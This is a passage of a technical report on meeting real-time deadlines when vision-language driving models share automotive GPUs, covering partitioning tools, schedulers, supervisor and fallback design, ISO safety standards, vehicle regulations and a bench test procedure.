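The main cost is that the GPU has to read the backbone's weights again for every chunk. Suppose the weights take up 2 GB, which Thor needs 7.3 ms to read at 273 GB/s. If reading and arithmetic overlap perfectly, each chunk takes as long as the slower of the two:

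| Chunks | Time per chunk | Whole prefill | GPU utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 ms | 30 ms | 0.81 |
| 3 | 10 ms | 30 ms | 0.81 |
| 6 | 7.3 ms | 44 ms | 0.95 |
| 10 | 7.3 ms | 73 ms | 1.25 |

Splitting the work into three chunks adds almost no time here because the arithmetic in each chunk takes at least as long as reading the weights. With six, the GPU spends part of each chunk waiting for weights. With ten, the GPU can't finish all its work in the time available, and the detector waits at least as long as it does with six. Real software also has to launch each chunk and reread the KV cache from the earlier ones, so even three chunks would add a little time.

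The software can instead pause between layers, which avoids the extra reading because each layer's weights are needed only once per pass. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) describes a scheduler that does this on computers whose CPU and GPU share memory. But one layer can take a while when the input is long. Zhang and Ma leave to future work the problem of dividing long prefills more finely without rereading weights too often or adding too much scheduling overhead.

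### The tools and what they leave shared

NVIDIA's chips offer several ways to divide the GPU. In this table, "Orin" and "Thor" mean the Jetson boards.

| Tool | What it separates | What tasks still share | Orin | Thor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream priorities | The order in which waiting kernels start | SMs, cache, bandwidth | Yes | Yes |
| Time slicing | Processes' turns on the GPU | Cache, bandwidth | Default | Default |
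| MPS | SMs, if engineers set fixed shares | Cache, bandwidth | Yes | Yes |
| Green contexts | SMs | Cache, bandwidth | Yes | Yes |
| MIG | SMs, cache and GPU bandwidth, according to NVIDIA | Memory capacity | No | Yes |
| Other accelerators | The processor itself | Memory bandwidth | Yes | Depends on the module |

**Stream priorities** are the simplest tool, but a GPU has only a few levels (six on the desktop card Zhu and colleagues used), so tasks of different urgency may share a level.

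**Time slicing** gives each process a turn on the GPU in rotation, regardless of deadlines. In *Holistic Heterogeneous Scheduling for Autonomous Applications*, Han and She (2025) made time slicing respond to priorities on the AGX Orin. Their software, XAuto, uses the GPU driver to stop giving turns to a less important process while an urgent one runs.

**MPS** (Multi-Process Service) lets kernels from several processes run at the same time. It has worked on Jetson boards since JetPack 6.1, a release of their system software, but users have reported problems in forum threads. One user found that MPS priorities don't work as expected on Orin (*GPU Isolation and MPS*), and another couldn't start MPS with fixed partitions (*STATIC PARTITIONING FAILED WITH NVIDIA MPS ON JETSON ORIN NANO*).

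**Green contexts** reserve groups of SMs for different streams in one process. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) gives the minimum group size as 4 SMs on Orin's generation of GPUs and 8 on recent ones. Thor has 20 SMs, so it has room for only two groups of 8.

**MIG** (Multi-Instance GPU) divides the GPU's hardware into partitions. NVIDIA added it to Jetson Thor in JetPack 7.2, with one partition of 12 SMs and one of 8. NVIDIA says each partition has dedicated cache and memory bandwidth, but the tests below don't cover MIG on Thor. Both partitions share the same pool of memory, so a program in one could still use up memory the other needs.

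MIG is also new on Jetson Thor. The forum post *Jetson Thor MIG support* reports that programs on the small partition hung if the large one was already busy, and that turning MIG back on after turning it off required a reboot. NVIDIA's staff could not reproduce the hang with a different program. DRIVE Thor may not have MIG. When a user asked about both boards in *Can ‘Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature‘ used for Jetson AGX Thor*, NVIDIA's reply, written before the release, promised support only for "AGX Thor".

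**Other accelerators** can take work off the GPU. The AGX Orin has two deep-learning accelerators (DLAs) and several image processors. They are usually slower than the GPU, but a detector that needs 20 ms on a DLA instead of 12 ms on the GPU would still meet its 33 ms deadline, however long the VLM's prefill took. XAuto measures each stage of the software on each processor, then calculates processor assignments and priorities before the car drives. In Han and She's tests, a perception pipeline ran 1.61 times as fast with XAuto as it did under ROS 2, a common robotics framework, with each stage on its fastest processor. The ROS 2 setup had put too many stages on the GPU.

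### How well partitions isolate tasks

Martín and colleagues tested isolation with six image-recognition networks. They first found the highest rate at which each network could run without missing its time limit. They then ran one copy of the network at that rate, gradually sped up a second copy beside it, and counted how often the first copy missed its time limit.

On an A100, a data-centre GPU, MIG's hardware partitions kept late runs close to zero for a medium-sized network. A large network still had some late runs at high rates, so the partitions didn't isolate it completely.

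With green contexts on the Orin Nano, the first network was late about as often as with no partitions, even though each copy had its own four SMs. This happened because keeping all eight SMs busy brought the board close to its power limit of about 20 W, and the GPU clock dropped to nearly half its maximum. On the AGX Orin, which has a higher power limit, the same partitions gave nearly ideal isolation. In a car, heat or a power limit could likewise slow every partition at once.

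The good result on the AGX Orin may not hold for a VLM. Green contexts don't divide memory bandwidth, and a VLM uses far more of it during decoding than an image classifier does. Zhang and Ma found that cutting a language model from 48 SMs to 8 did very little to protect CPU tasks that shared memory with it. A test for a car should therefore run a decoding VLM in one partition and measure the detector in the other.

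### Running the most urgent task first

UrgenGo leaves the GPU undivided and changes the order of work as deadlines approach. For each chain of tasks, from sensor input to final output, it calculates:

urgency = 1 ÷ (time until the deadline − estimated work remaining)

For example, a chain with 120 ms left and 57 ms of work to do has 63 ms to spare, so its urgency is 0.016. If it waits 40 ms, it has 23 ms to spare and its urgency rises to 0.043.

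The software sits between the driving programs and NVIDIA's CUDA library, so it doesn't need the programs' source code. It reserves the highest stream priority for very urgent tasks and briefly holds back less urgent kernels while those tasks run. Because the CPU runs ahead of the GPU, the software also checks progress after about every half millisecond of GPU work.

Zhu and colleagues recorded two weeks of data from the bus's three lidars and six cameras, then replayed it on a computer with an RTX 3070 Ti desktop card. They built 11 chains for perception, localisation, path finding, calibration and text generation. The main tests used the ten without the language model. Deadlines were 60 ms for 40% of the chains and 120 ms for the rest. PAAM, the best earlier scheduler, gives each chain a fixed priority and needs access to the source code. This table shows the average share of missed deadlines.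 The values for CUDA and PAAM in the first two rows are calculated from the reported reductions.

| Test | Standard CUDA | PAAM | UrgenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop card, 90% of the normal data rate | 18% | 10% | 3.8% |
| Desktop card, normal data rate | 20% | 14% | 6.4% |
| Jetson AGX Orin, 8-bit networks | 29.9% | 20.1% | 7.8% |

The paper's main figure, 61% fewer misses than PAAM, comes from the first row. The reduction was 54% at the normal data rate and 48% in a two-hour live run.

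UrgenGo still misses deadlines too often for a car. It missed 6.4% of them, and at that rate a task running ten times a second would miss one about every 1.6 seconds. The example requirements given earlier for detection allow only 1 miss in 10,000. The tests were deliberately demanding, though. When no deadlines were halved, every scheduler, including standard CUDA, missed fewer than 1.5%. An engineer may therefore gain as much from reducing the load as from using a better scheduler.

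VLMs could also be harder to schedule than the networks in the main tests. When the researchers lengthened each kernel from 0.05 to 2 ms while keeping the total work the same, UrgenGo's miss rate rose by 4.9 percentage points. In a separate test with five chains, including a 7-billion-weight language model, the miss rate stayed below 5%. But that model only had to produce text at reading speed, about five tokens a second, a much easier target than planning a path.

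### When the GPU slows the CPU

A GPU scheduler doesn't protect tasks that run on the CPU, such as tracking or steering control. Zhang and Ma studied this on the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer whose CPU and GPU share memory with a bandwidth of 273 GB/s, the same as Thor's. Running a language model on its GPU made a mix of CPU tasks take 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. On a server whose GPU had separate memory, the CPU tasks didn't slow down.

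Ripple, their scheduler, limits how much data the GPU may move while a CPU job with a deadline is running:

allowed GPU traffic = (deadline − time the job needs alone) ÷ delay per gigabyte

Suppose a CPU job has a 60 ms deadline and takes 40 ms when it runs alone, and each gigabyte of GPU traffic delays it by 2 ms. The GPU can then move at most 10 GB during the job without making it miss its deadline. An 8-billion-weight model in 16-bit form reads about 15 GB for each token, so it can get through only about two-thirds of a token within that limit. Ripple therefore pauses the model between layers. It sends only a few layers to the GPU at a time because it can't recall them once sent, and it updates its estimate of the delay after each CPU job.

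Zhang and Ma tested four mixes of CPU and GPU work. The CPU tasks included mapping obstacles and measuring distance from pairs of images, and most ran every 100 ms. Ripple was the only method that consistently kept missed deadlines under 2% for every CPU task while the VLM also met its deadlines. In one mix, they compared Ripple with an ordinary pause command that stopped the models whenever a CPU job was running. Under that command, the worst-affected CPU task missed 84.8% of its deadlines because the pause took effect only after the current pass through the model. Ripple met the 2% target while producing about 90% as much language-model output as the pause command.

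The result shows that a scheduler can protect CPU tasks without hardware that measures or limits bandwidth. The VLM in these tests had 5 or 10 seconds for each image, so they don't show that a VLM could run fast enough for driving while the CPU tasks are protected. A 2% miss rate would also be far too high for steering control, which has a hard deadline. Ripple requires changes to the inference software and uses one of the computer's ten fast CPU cores.

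### When the CPU slows the GPU

The CPU can also delay work on the GPU, because it normally has to detect each new camera frame, launch the kernels and wait for them to finish. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026), Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues measured this on a workstation whose CPU was busy with other programs. One image-recognition network usually took 0.83 ms, but its slowest run took nearly 100 ms, even though the program that launched it had a CPU core to itself. Such a delay could make a planner miss its deadline even when the GPU is almost idle.

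One approach removes the CPU from the processing loop. The CPU launches the whole sequence of kernels once, and the GPU then checks for new frames, processes them and sends out the results by itself. Across five networks under the same CPU load, the gap between the fastest and slowest run was at most 0.09 ms. On an industrial computer with an added workstation graphics card, the slowest camera image took 13.35 ms from capture to display instead of 18.83 ms, and the variation between images fell from 4.83 to 0.66 ms.

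Tasks still share cache and memory bandwidth under GPU-resident execution. In tests, the slowest runs took longer when the number of simultaneous loops rose from one to five, even though each loop had its own SMs. The method also needs a fixed sequence of operations and a fixed memory layout, so it suits a detector or a safety check better than a VLM whose text varies in length. The tests didn't include a VLM.

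### Old frames waiting in queues

If a network processes frames more slowly than the camera produces them, frames build up in its queue and it may process old ones. This becomes worse when several networks' results for the same frame have to be combined. In *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026), Liu, Shin and colleagues ran three networks on one data-centre GPU, for object detection, lane detection and segmentation (labelling each part of the image). The fusion program that combined their results received all three for only 8.6% of frames.

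PP-DNN selects frames that differ noticeably from the previous one or show a demanding traffic scene. It crops them to the important regions and drops frames for any network that has fallen too far behind. When a network skips a frame, PP-DNN estimates the result from earlier detections and the movement of tracked objects.

PP-DNN raised the share of frames with a complete set of results to 62.5% and cut the average delay from 1,989 to 349 ms. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper also gives the original system's 99th-percentile delay as 815 ms, which can't be right if the average was 1,989 ms.

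Most of the additional results are predictions. The segmentation network processed 322 frames, while the system produced 1,642 complete sets, so at least 80% of the sets contain a predicted result. Prediction works for a car that keeps moving steadily, but not for a pedestrian who has just appeared, because the system has no earlier position to extrapolate from. Even without prediction, dropping old frames cut the longest delay from 2,072 to 797 ms.

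### How contention appears in logs

Average latency can hide contention. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, average latency was 74.0 ms with UrgenGo and 74.7 ms with PAAM, although UrgenGo missed far fewer deadlines in tests with similar settings. Engineers therefore need to log when each task's input arrived, when the CPU launched its kernels, and when the GPU started and finished them. They also need to log the frame number, the GPU clock speed and which other tasks were running.

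| What the log shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Kernels start late but run at normal speed | Another task is using the SMs |
| Kernels start on time but run slowly at a normal clock speed | Competition for cache or memory bandwidth |
| All GPU tasks slow down as the clock speed falls | A power or heat limit |
| The GPU is free, but kernels launch late | A delay on the CPU |
| Results come from old frames | A queue is building up |

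In an early test, Liu and colleagues found many frames 10 to 15 places behind the newest one. At 30 frames a second, they were a third to half a second old before processing began. Repeating bursts of late results are another clue, because schedules that drift in and out of step can cause them, as in the detector example. Zhu and colleagues saw peaks in missed deadlines that followed the sensors' timing.

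Some useful measurements aren't available. The DGX Spark has no counters for memory traffic. On Jetson Thor, the standard tools don't report memory use for each MIG partition, according to the forum thread *Can we fix the number of GPU Cores used*. They also list the smaller partition as having 6 SMs when it has 8. If engineers can't find a cause in the log, they can replay the same recorded drive with one task switched off at a time.

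### Fixed partitions or dynamic sharing

A fixed partition wastes capacity whenever its task is idle. On the Orin Nano, the largest network in Martín and colleagues' tests processed 33 images a second with the whole GPU and 18 with half of it. Two busy halves would therefore process 36 images a second, slightly more than the undivided GPU. But if one half were idle, the other would still be limited to 18.

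Partitions also make each run slower. Suppose the detector and VLM from the earlier example move to Thor's two MIG partitions, and their running times are inversely proportional to the number of SMs they have. The detector takes 30 ms on 8 SMs and the VLM takes 75 ms on 12. Both still meet their deadlines, but the detector always finished within 22 ms with chunked prefill on the undivided GPU. If the detector's running time on the full GPU grew from 12 to 14 ms, it would take 35 ms in its partition and miss every deadline. Giving it a few more SMs wouldn't be possible, because Thor's partition sizes are fixed.

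Partitioning the GPU lets engineers test each partition mostly by itself. If the detector's partition isolates it, a new cabin assistant in the other partition shouldn't change the detector's timing. This helps with freedom from interference, the safety requirement that a fault in one task must not disturb a more critical one. Engineers still have to test with heavy memory traffic from the CPU and at the lowest clock speed the car's computer may reach.

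With dynamic sharing, a task's delay depends on what every other task is doing. Fixed priorities make the worst-case delay easier to calculate. The detector's worst case is its own running time plus the longest piece of VLM work that can block it, or 12 + 10 = 22 ms, with an allowance for memory contention. UrgenGo's priorities change as the car drives, and it sets its threshold for "very urgent" from recorded runs. Its worst case is therefore much harder to calculate, and a new model or a busier street could change the order in which tasks run.

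Engineers can combine the two methods by giving the emergency-braking check its own partition or accelerator and letting the less critical tasks share the rest of the GPU. The check then keeps its processor time even if the scheduler schedules the other tasks badly, but engineers still need to prevent those tasks' memory traffic from slowing it down.

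## Handling late, missing or wrong answers

Every driving model will eventually miss its deadline, stop responding or misread a scene. Engineers therefore put a small program, called the supervisor, between the model and the car's controller. The model proposes a path, and the supervisor either passes it on or switches the car to a fallback. Xiaomi-Drive-o1 does this with a rule check and a fallback.

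| Failure | How the car detects it | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Late answer | Capture time of the newest camera frame | Discard it and keep the last valid plan for a limited time |
| No answer | Watchdog timer | Hand over to a simpler planner and restart the model |
| Malformed or endless output | Token limit and format check | Treat it as no answer |
| Confident misreading | Rule checks against separate sensors | Try another candidate path, then hand over |
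| Memory or hardware fault | Error-correcting memory, checksums, test inputs | Hand over, then stop safely |
| Throttling from heat | Temperature and clock speed | Drop less important work and slow down |

### Late and missing answers

The supervisor calculates a plan's age from the capture time of the newest camera frame used to make it. The camera has to supply that time, because if the computer timestamps images on arrival, a frozen camera that keeps sending the same picture will look up to date.

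Short freezes in the images a model receives may do little harm. In simulator tests, Huang and colleagues froze the images in random bursts of up to one or three seconds while the model still received the car's current speed and position, and collision rates stayed close to normal. But a freeze is most dangerous when something new enters the scene, and random bursts rarely happen at that moment.

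A system that discards late plans needs something to replace them. In the same simulator, Orion took 1,020 ms per plan, longer than either deadline tested, so it missed every deadline and the car never left the start. A car already moving at 30 m/s would have had no plan to follow.

If no answer comes, there is no time stamp to check. A watchdog timer covers this case. It counts down and triggers a handover if it reaches zero before the monitored program resets it. Only a plan that passes the supervisor's checks should reset the timer, because a background thread could keep resetting it after the model has hung. The timer should also run on a separate chip, because a crash of the main processor would stop a timer running there.

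### Malformed and endless output

A token limit stops a model that generates too much text. A backbone the size of Alpamayo 2 Edge's takes about 9 ms per token with ordinary decoding. If everything else takes 60 ms, the 340 ms motorway deadline allows 31 tokens, and a limit of 25 leaves 55 ms to spare. But cutting an explanation off mid-sentence gives the action head an input unlike its training data, so developers need to either train the model on shortened explanations or reject any run that is cut off.

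The supervisor then checks that a path from Alpamayo consists of 64 pairs of ordinary numbers and that the car can physically follow it. The limit on curvature depends on speed, because sideways acceleration is speed squared times curvature (v²·κ). A curve with a radius of 100 m requires 1 m/s² at 10 m/s but 9 m/s² at 30 m/s, which is close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road.

### Confident misreadings

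A path can arrive on time and in the right format and still lead through a pedestrian. The supervisor therefore checks the path against obstacles found by a separate detector, the edges of the road and the space the car needs to brake.

These checks are fast enough to run on every plan. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which describes a driving system tested in the CARLA simulator, reports 12.0 ms for checking one path and 78.6 ms for a batch of candidates. Asking a VLM how to recover took a median of 8.89 s with Qwen3.5-9B and 4.36 s with GPT-6 Astra, whose figure includes network time. At 30 m/s, a car travels 0.36 m during the single check and 267 m while waiting for Qwen. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis can cause the collision it should prevent.

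### Memory faults, hardware faults and heat

A single flipped bit can ruin a weight. In BF16, flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.01 into about 3 × 10³⁶. NVFP4 limits the damage because a flipped bit in a 4-bit weight can't move that weight outside its block's range. However, a flipped bit in the block's scale changes all 16 weights in the block.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with the data, commonly 8 for every 64, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. It can't detect wrong data written by a faulty program. To catch such errors in the model's weights, the software can compute their checksum and compare it with the original checksum. Reading 8 GB of weights takes 29 ms at Thor's full memory bandwidth, so the software should check a small slice at a time. It can also occasionally run a stored test image through the model and compare the output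 with a known result, which tests the arithmetic units as well.

Sensor faults need their own checks because the resulting paths can look plausible. Huang and colleagues blacked out the two side cameras feeding their van's LTF model. While a human drove one trip, the model's plans stayed a median of 0.77 m from the driven path. But on both trips where the model drove, the van left its lane.

An overheating computer slows down before anything breaks, so the supervisor can act early. If throttling doubled Alpamayo 2 Edge's slowest published time from 190 to 380 ms, the model would miss the 340 ms motorway deadline. The supervisor could first pause the cabin assistant and shorten the explanations. If that isn't enough, it can slow the car. At 25 m/s, with the same 120 m view, the deadline rises to 1.0 s.

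### From a missed deadline to full braking

The following timeline uses the earlier motorway example, in which a car at 30 m/s can see 120 m ahead and brakes at 4.9 m/s². The VLA has 340 ms per run. A simpler fallback planner needs 50 ms.

- **0 s:** A stopped car comes into view 120 m ahead, just after the camera has captured a frame.
- **0.10 s:** That frame reaches the VLA, which starts a run.
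- **0.44 s:** The VLA delivers a plan to keep going. It starts its next run on a newer frame that shows the stopped car.
- **0.73 s:** The VLA hasn't finished. The fallback planner starts on the latest detections.
- **0.78 s:** The VLA misses its deadline and the watchdog expires. The fallback plan is ready, and the supervisor switches to it.
- **0.93 s:** The brakes reach full force. The car has travelled 27.9 m and needs another 91.8 m to stop.

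The car stops only about 0.3 m short of the obstacle because the 340 ms deadline uses up nearly all of the available distance. A real design would leave a larger margin, and a separate emergency-braking check might react sooner.

The fallback needs reserved computing time because it has to start before anyone knows whether it will be needed. If it started only when the watchdog expired, the brakes would act 50 ms later and the car would hit the obstacle at about 13 km/h. If it also had to wait half a second for the hung model to release the GPU, the impact speed would be about 45 km/h.

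Reserving 50 ms in every 340 ms for the fallback plan takes up about 15% of a processor, although the VLA usually finishes in time and the car doesn't use the plan. Other programs can use this time only if the software can interrupt them immediately. That rules out long GPU kernels, so the fallback should run on reserved CPU cores, a separate accelerator or its own GPU partition.

### Keeping the last plan, slowing down and stopping

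The car can keep its last valid plan for longer at lower speeds. With the same view and brakes, the plan could be up to 0.79 s old at 30 m/s, 2.1 s at 25 m/s and 3.8 s at 20 m/s before the fallback had to take over. These limits assume a stopped obstacle that comes into view at 120 m. Another car could cut in at close range, so the emergency-braking check has to keep running throughout.

*Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) describes a planner that takes advice from a language model and reuses a stored plan for about four seconds. The planner drops the plan as soon as an assumption behind it fails, the scene drifts too far from the forecast or the plan's time runs out. A conventional rule-based action then replaces the plan within one control step.

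The response can also be partial. *ActFovea* (2026), a safeguard for robot arms, has one monitor that checks for mismatches between images and actions and another that verifies the action. Each can scale down the motion or limit how far ahead the robot may act. The system multiplies the two scaling factors and applies the shorter limit. If one monitor allowed 80% of the planned motion and the other 50%, the robot would make 40% of it. A car can't use this method directly, because halving the steering in a bend would take it off the road. The car's supervisor should reduce speed and then plan steering to match.

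Stopping the car can create new problems. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose VLMs drove a real Toyota Corolla with timed motion commands, and the median wait for a new command ranged from 4.9 to 22.2 s. Stopping whenever a command expired made turns harder, because the car's power steering turned the wheels only once the car was rolling. From a standstill, the wheel took a median of 4.0 s to complete 90% of a steering change, compared with 1.9 s on the move. A car that stops in a live motorway lane also risks being hit from behind. The fallback planner therefore needs lane detection and a map as well as brakes, so that it can steer to a hard shoulder or a quieter road.

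Developers can also train the model itself to stop. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) presents a method that first checks whether holding still is the right response, then trains the model on fallback actions alongside its normal tasks. This training can help when the model detects that a scene is too difficult, but not when the model has crashed or its answer is late.

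### What the ISO standards ask

ISO 26262 covers harm caused by faults in a car's electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily people could control it. These ratings determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest, or QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough. A driverless car steering into oncoming traffic would rate D.

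Under the standard, the manufacturer works out the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time between a fault and the harm it could cause. The standard sets no deadline in milliseconds. In the timeline above, the VLA's failed run began at 0.44 s and the brakes had to act by 0.94 s, so the interval was 0.50 s. Detection, handover and brake build-up took 0.49 s.

ISO 26262 also requires freedom from interference between programs. A VLM could violate this requirement by holding on to the GPU, overwriting the fallback's memory or sending the fallback corrupt data. The manufacturer has to show that the design prevents all three.

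The standard also allows decomposition, in which engineers split a requirement between independent channels. They can divide an ASIL D requirement into D and QM, C and A, or B and B. Each channel must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and no single cause may disable both. Two programs that share a power supply, a clock or a speed sensor may not meet the second condition.

ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without any fault. For example, a model might mistake a white trailer for bright sky while every chip and program works as specified. ISO 26262 is of little help here because it deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448 calls for developers to look for the conditions that trigger such errors, reduce the risk from those they find, and show that any they haven't found are rare enough.

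ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies both ideas to AI in road vehicles. It covers training data, model development, the argument that the system is safe enough, and monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard. It doesn't create a separate integrity level for AI or an easier way to reach ASIL D.

### Whether a VLM can carry a high integrity level

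Under ISO 26262, engineers should trace each safety requirement to the software that fulfils it and test that software thoroughly. They can do this for the program that runs a VLM, but not for its billions of trained weights, because no particular weight implements "stop for pedestrians".

Test driving is too slow to show that a model's dangerous errors are rare enough. ASIL D requires dangerous random hardware failures to occur less than once per 100 million hours. That limit gives a sense of scale, though it doesn't apply to a model's mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that a model's dangerous errors are equally rare, test cars would have to drive about 300 million hours without one. That would take a thousand cars 34 years of driving day and night, and retraining the model would call the result into question.

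A carmaker can instead treat the VLM as a QM component that proposes plans and place the ASIL D requirement on a separate channel that checks them. The checking channel has a much simpler task, because it only has to establish whether something solid is in the path, and lidar and radar measure distance directly. It still needs perception, and modern detectors are also neural networks, but engineers can write most of the remaining code conventionally and test it against a specification.

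This split works only where the checking channel can meet the requirement by itself. A lidar check can stop the car from hitting a wall, whatever the VLM plans, but it can't tell that a police officer is waving the car to the side of the road. EU rules require a driverless car to interact safely with such officers, so if only the VLM understands the gesture, the car depends on the VLM to meet that requirement. The carmaker has to add another way of recognising officers, have the car slow down and call a remote operator when it detects a person in the road, or keep the car out of places where officers are likely to direct traffic.

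### Does a rule-based checker get in the way?

A checker written for ordinary traffic can block the unusual manoeuvres that are the main reason for having a VLM. If a lorry has broken down across the lane, the right response may be to cross a solid line, and a strict rule would leave the car stuck behind it. A checker can also intervene needlessly on normal roads. If it wrongly rejects one plan in 10,000 and the model produces three plans a second, this will happen about once an hour. On a motorway, unnecessary hard braking can cause a crash.

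One remedy is to separate physical limits from traffic rules. The checker would never allow a path through a detected obstacle, but it could allow the car to cross a solid line slowly when the oncoming lane is clear. Someone still has to write and test these exceptions, and a VLM's report of a blocked lane must not be enough on its own to trigger one, because the report could be wrong.

The checker can also correct a plan instead of vetoing it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a robot safety filter that draws 100 variations of the proposed action and 100 actions from a network trained for safety. Another network scores whether the robot can still avoid danger after each one, and the filter picks the acceptable action closest to the original. This preserves more of the intended task, but the search is slow, according to the paper. Using the safety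 network's action directly was about as safe on most tasks, with some loss of performance. Because the scores come from a trained network, a car would still need an independent rule check behind the filter.

The other objection is that a checker may miss the same things as the model, even if the two share no backbone. If both use the same cameras, glare can hide a cyclist from both. Using lidar or radar for the checker removes that common cause of failure. Taking speed from a separate sensor removes another, since false speed readings misled the models that Winter and colleagues tested. Heavy rain and fog can weaken cameras and lidar together, so the car also needs to slow down when visibility drops. The objection is strongest for hazards that depend on meaning. Floodwater of unknown depth may look like a flat surface to lidar, and a checker that detects only solid objects would approve a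 path into it.

### Vehicle rules in the UN, EU, US and China

The rules depend on who is responsible for driving. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road. At Level 3, the car drives but may ask the driver to take over, and at Level 4 it must drive within set limits without relying on a driver.

The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). One of them, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

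According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, a system that relies on a person must check that the person is ready before handing over. If nobody responds, the car has to bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* describe the drafts as relying more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, so a manufacturer has to justify its own timing limits. The place where the car stops may receive less scrutiny. In a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering body SAE noted that the draft did not require a report when a car reached this condition in an unsafe place.

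EU Regulation 2022/1426 (text on EUR-Lex) already covers fully automated vehicles. The system must diagnose its own faults and, if it can no longer drive, stop the car in the safest possible place. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure. Stopping from 30 m/s at that rate takes 112.5 m. In the timeline above, a car braking this gently would hit the obstacle at about 46 km/h, so such a stop can't replace emergency braking, which the regulation requires separately.

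The performance requirements set no maximum time for planning or detecting a fault. The car must record failures and fallback manoeuvres, but the time stamps need only be accurate to one second. The timeline above lasts 0.93 s, so investigators would need the carmaker's own, more precise logs to reconstruct it. The European Commission's March amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds requirements for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. Other driverless uses remain limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year.

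The UN's global rule doesn't apply automatically in the US. Each country decides how much of it to adopt, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), in which NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, asked for comments on the draft. NHTSA says US rules require companies to report incidents involving automated driving and Level 2 systems. These reports can reveal a bad fallback after an incident, but the reporting requirement doesn't specify beforehand what the fallback should be.

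China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 cars, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires simulation, field and road tests, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that an earlier draft brought Level 3 cars closer to Level 4, where the car can't rely on a driver to take over. Level 2 cars come under GB 47955-2026 from 1 January 2027, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. The draft of that standard required continuous checks for drivers who take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. Gasgoo reports that it also covered interventions to reduce risk and the choice of a stopping place.

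### What a certified chip or operating system covers

A certificate applies to a particular product and version. Wessling (2022) reported in *NVIDIA DRIVE OS earns safety certification* that the inspection company TÜV SÜD had found that NVIDIA's DRIVE OS 5.2 met ASIL B. According to NVIDIA, TÜV SÜD later certified DriveOS 6.0 to ASIL D. For the newer generation, NVIDIA describes DRIVE Thor as "developed for" ASIL D and DriveOS 7 as "targeting" it, but neither phrase means that a certificate exists.

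Halos Core, the successor to DriveOS, is part of the Halos OS safety platform. An NVIDIA post carried by Self Driving Cars 360 describes it as certified and ASIL D compliant, with a hypervisor that keeps failures elsewhere from reaching the vehicle controls. Halos Core also includes safety-certified support for CUDA and TensorRT, the software through which a model uses the GPU. Halos OS adds rule-based functions that monitor AI models and keep them within limits, according to *NVIDIA Unveils Halos OS as a Security Platform for Robotaxis*.

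Such a platform can provide much of the evidence for freedom from interference. If the VLM crashes, a certified operating system should stop it from overwriting the fallback planner's memory. But the certificate doesn't cover the carmaker's model, its latency when running alongside the car's other software, or whether it recognises a child at the roadside. Halos Core also supplies TensorRT Edge-LLM, an open-source framework for running language models. An assessor should check whether the certificate includes that framework or only the layers beneath it.

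Suppliers usually certify a platform before they know which car will use it, so they have to make assumptions about its use, such as how quickly the car will react to an error signal. The carmaker has to show that its design meets those assumptions. It also has to use the right configuration, because the development profile of DriveOS Linux leaves out the safety extensions that the production profile switches on. A result from a development kit may therefore not apply to the software in the finished car.

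Regulators approve the whole vehicle, including its computer. According to Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, six companies were building European robotaxis, vans or trucks on NVIDIA's Hyperion platform in October 2026. None was running a full commercial service on public roads, and most of the projects still needed regulatory approval.

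## Testing the system on the vehicle's own hardware

A platform's certificate doesn't cover the model's latency, so the carmaker has to measure it under the conditions the computer will face on the road. An assessor then has to judge whether the measurements show that the model meets its deadline.

### A test procedure

Engineers can do most of the testing on a bench, with the car's computer in a heated chamber. They play recorded drives through its normal camera and lidar connections, so the timings include image transfer and preparation.

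1. **Fix the configuration.** Use the production computer with its production software, cooling and power mode, and note every version number.
2. **Run the full software load.** This includes detection, tracking, driver monitoring, data recording, and the supervisor with its fallback. Keep the cabin assistant busy with long questions.
3. **Heat the enclosure.** Set the chamber to the highest temperature the carmaker allows around the computer, and start timing when the chip's temperature has levelled off.
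4. **Use the longest inputs and outputs.** Feed in every camera and the longest navigation instruction, start with an empty cache, and include explanations that reach the token limit.
5. **Run for many hours.** Slow memory leaks and rare delays don't appear in a ten-minute test.
6. **Restart repeatedly.** Restart the whole computer and also single programs, because their start times can determine whether their schedules collide.
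7. **Cause failures.** Stop the model, freeze a camera and flood the memory with traffic, and time the handover to the fallback in each case.

These are the main quantities to record:

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Latency from sensor to actuator | From camera capture to the brakes or steering responding |
| Tail latency | The 99th and 99.99th percentiles and the slowest run |
| Miss rate | Separately for each temperature, load and type of scene |
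| Longest run of consecutive misses | From the full log, including the minutes after a restart |
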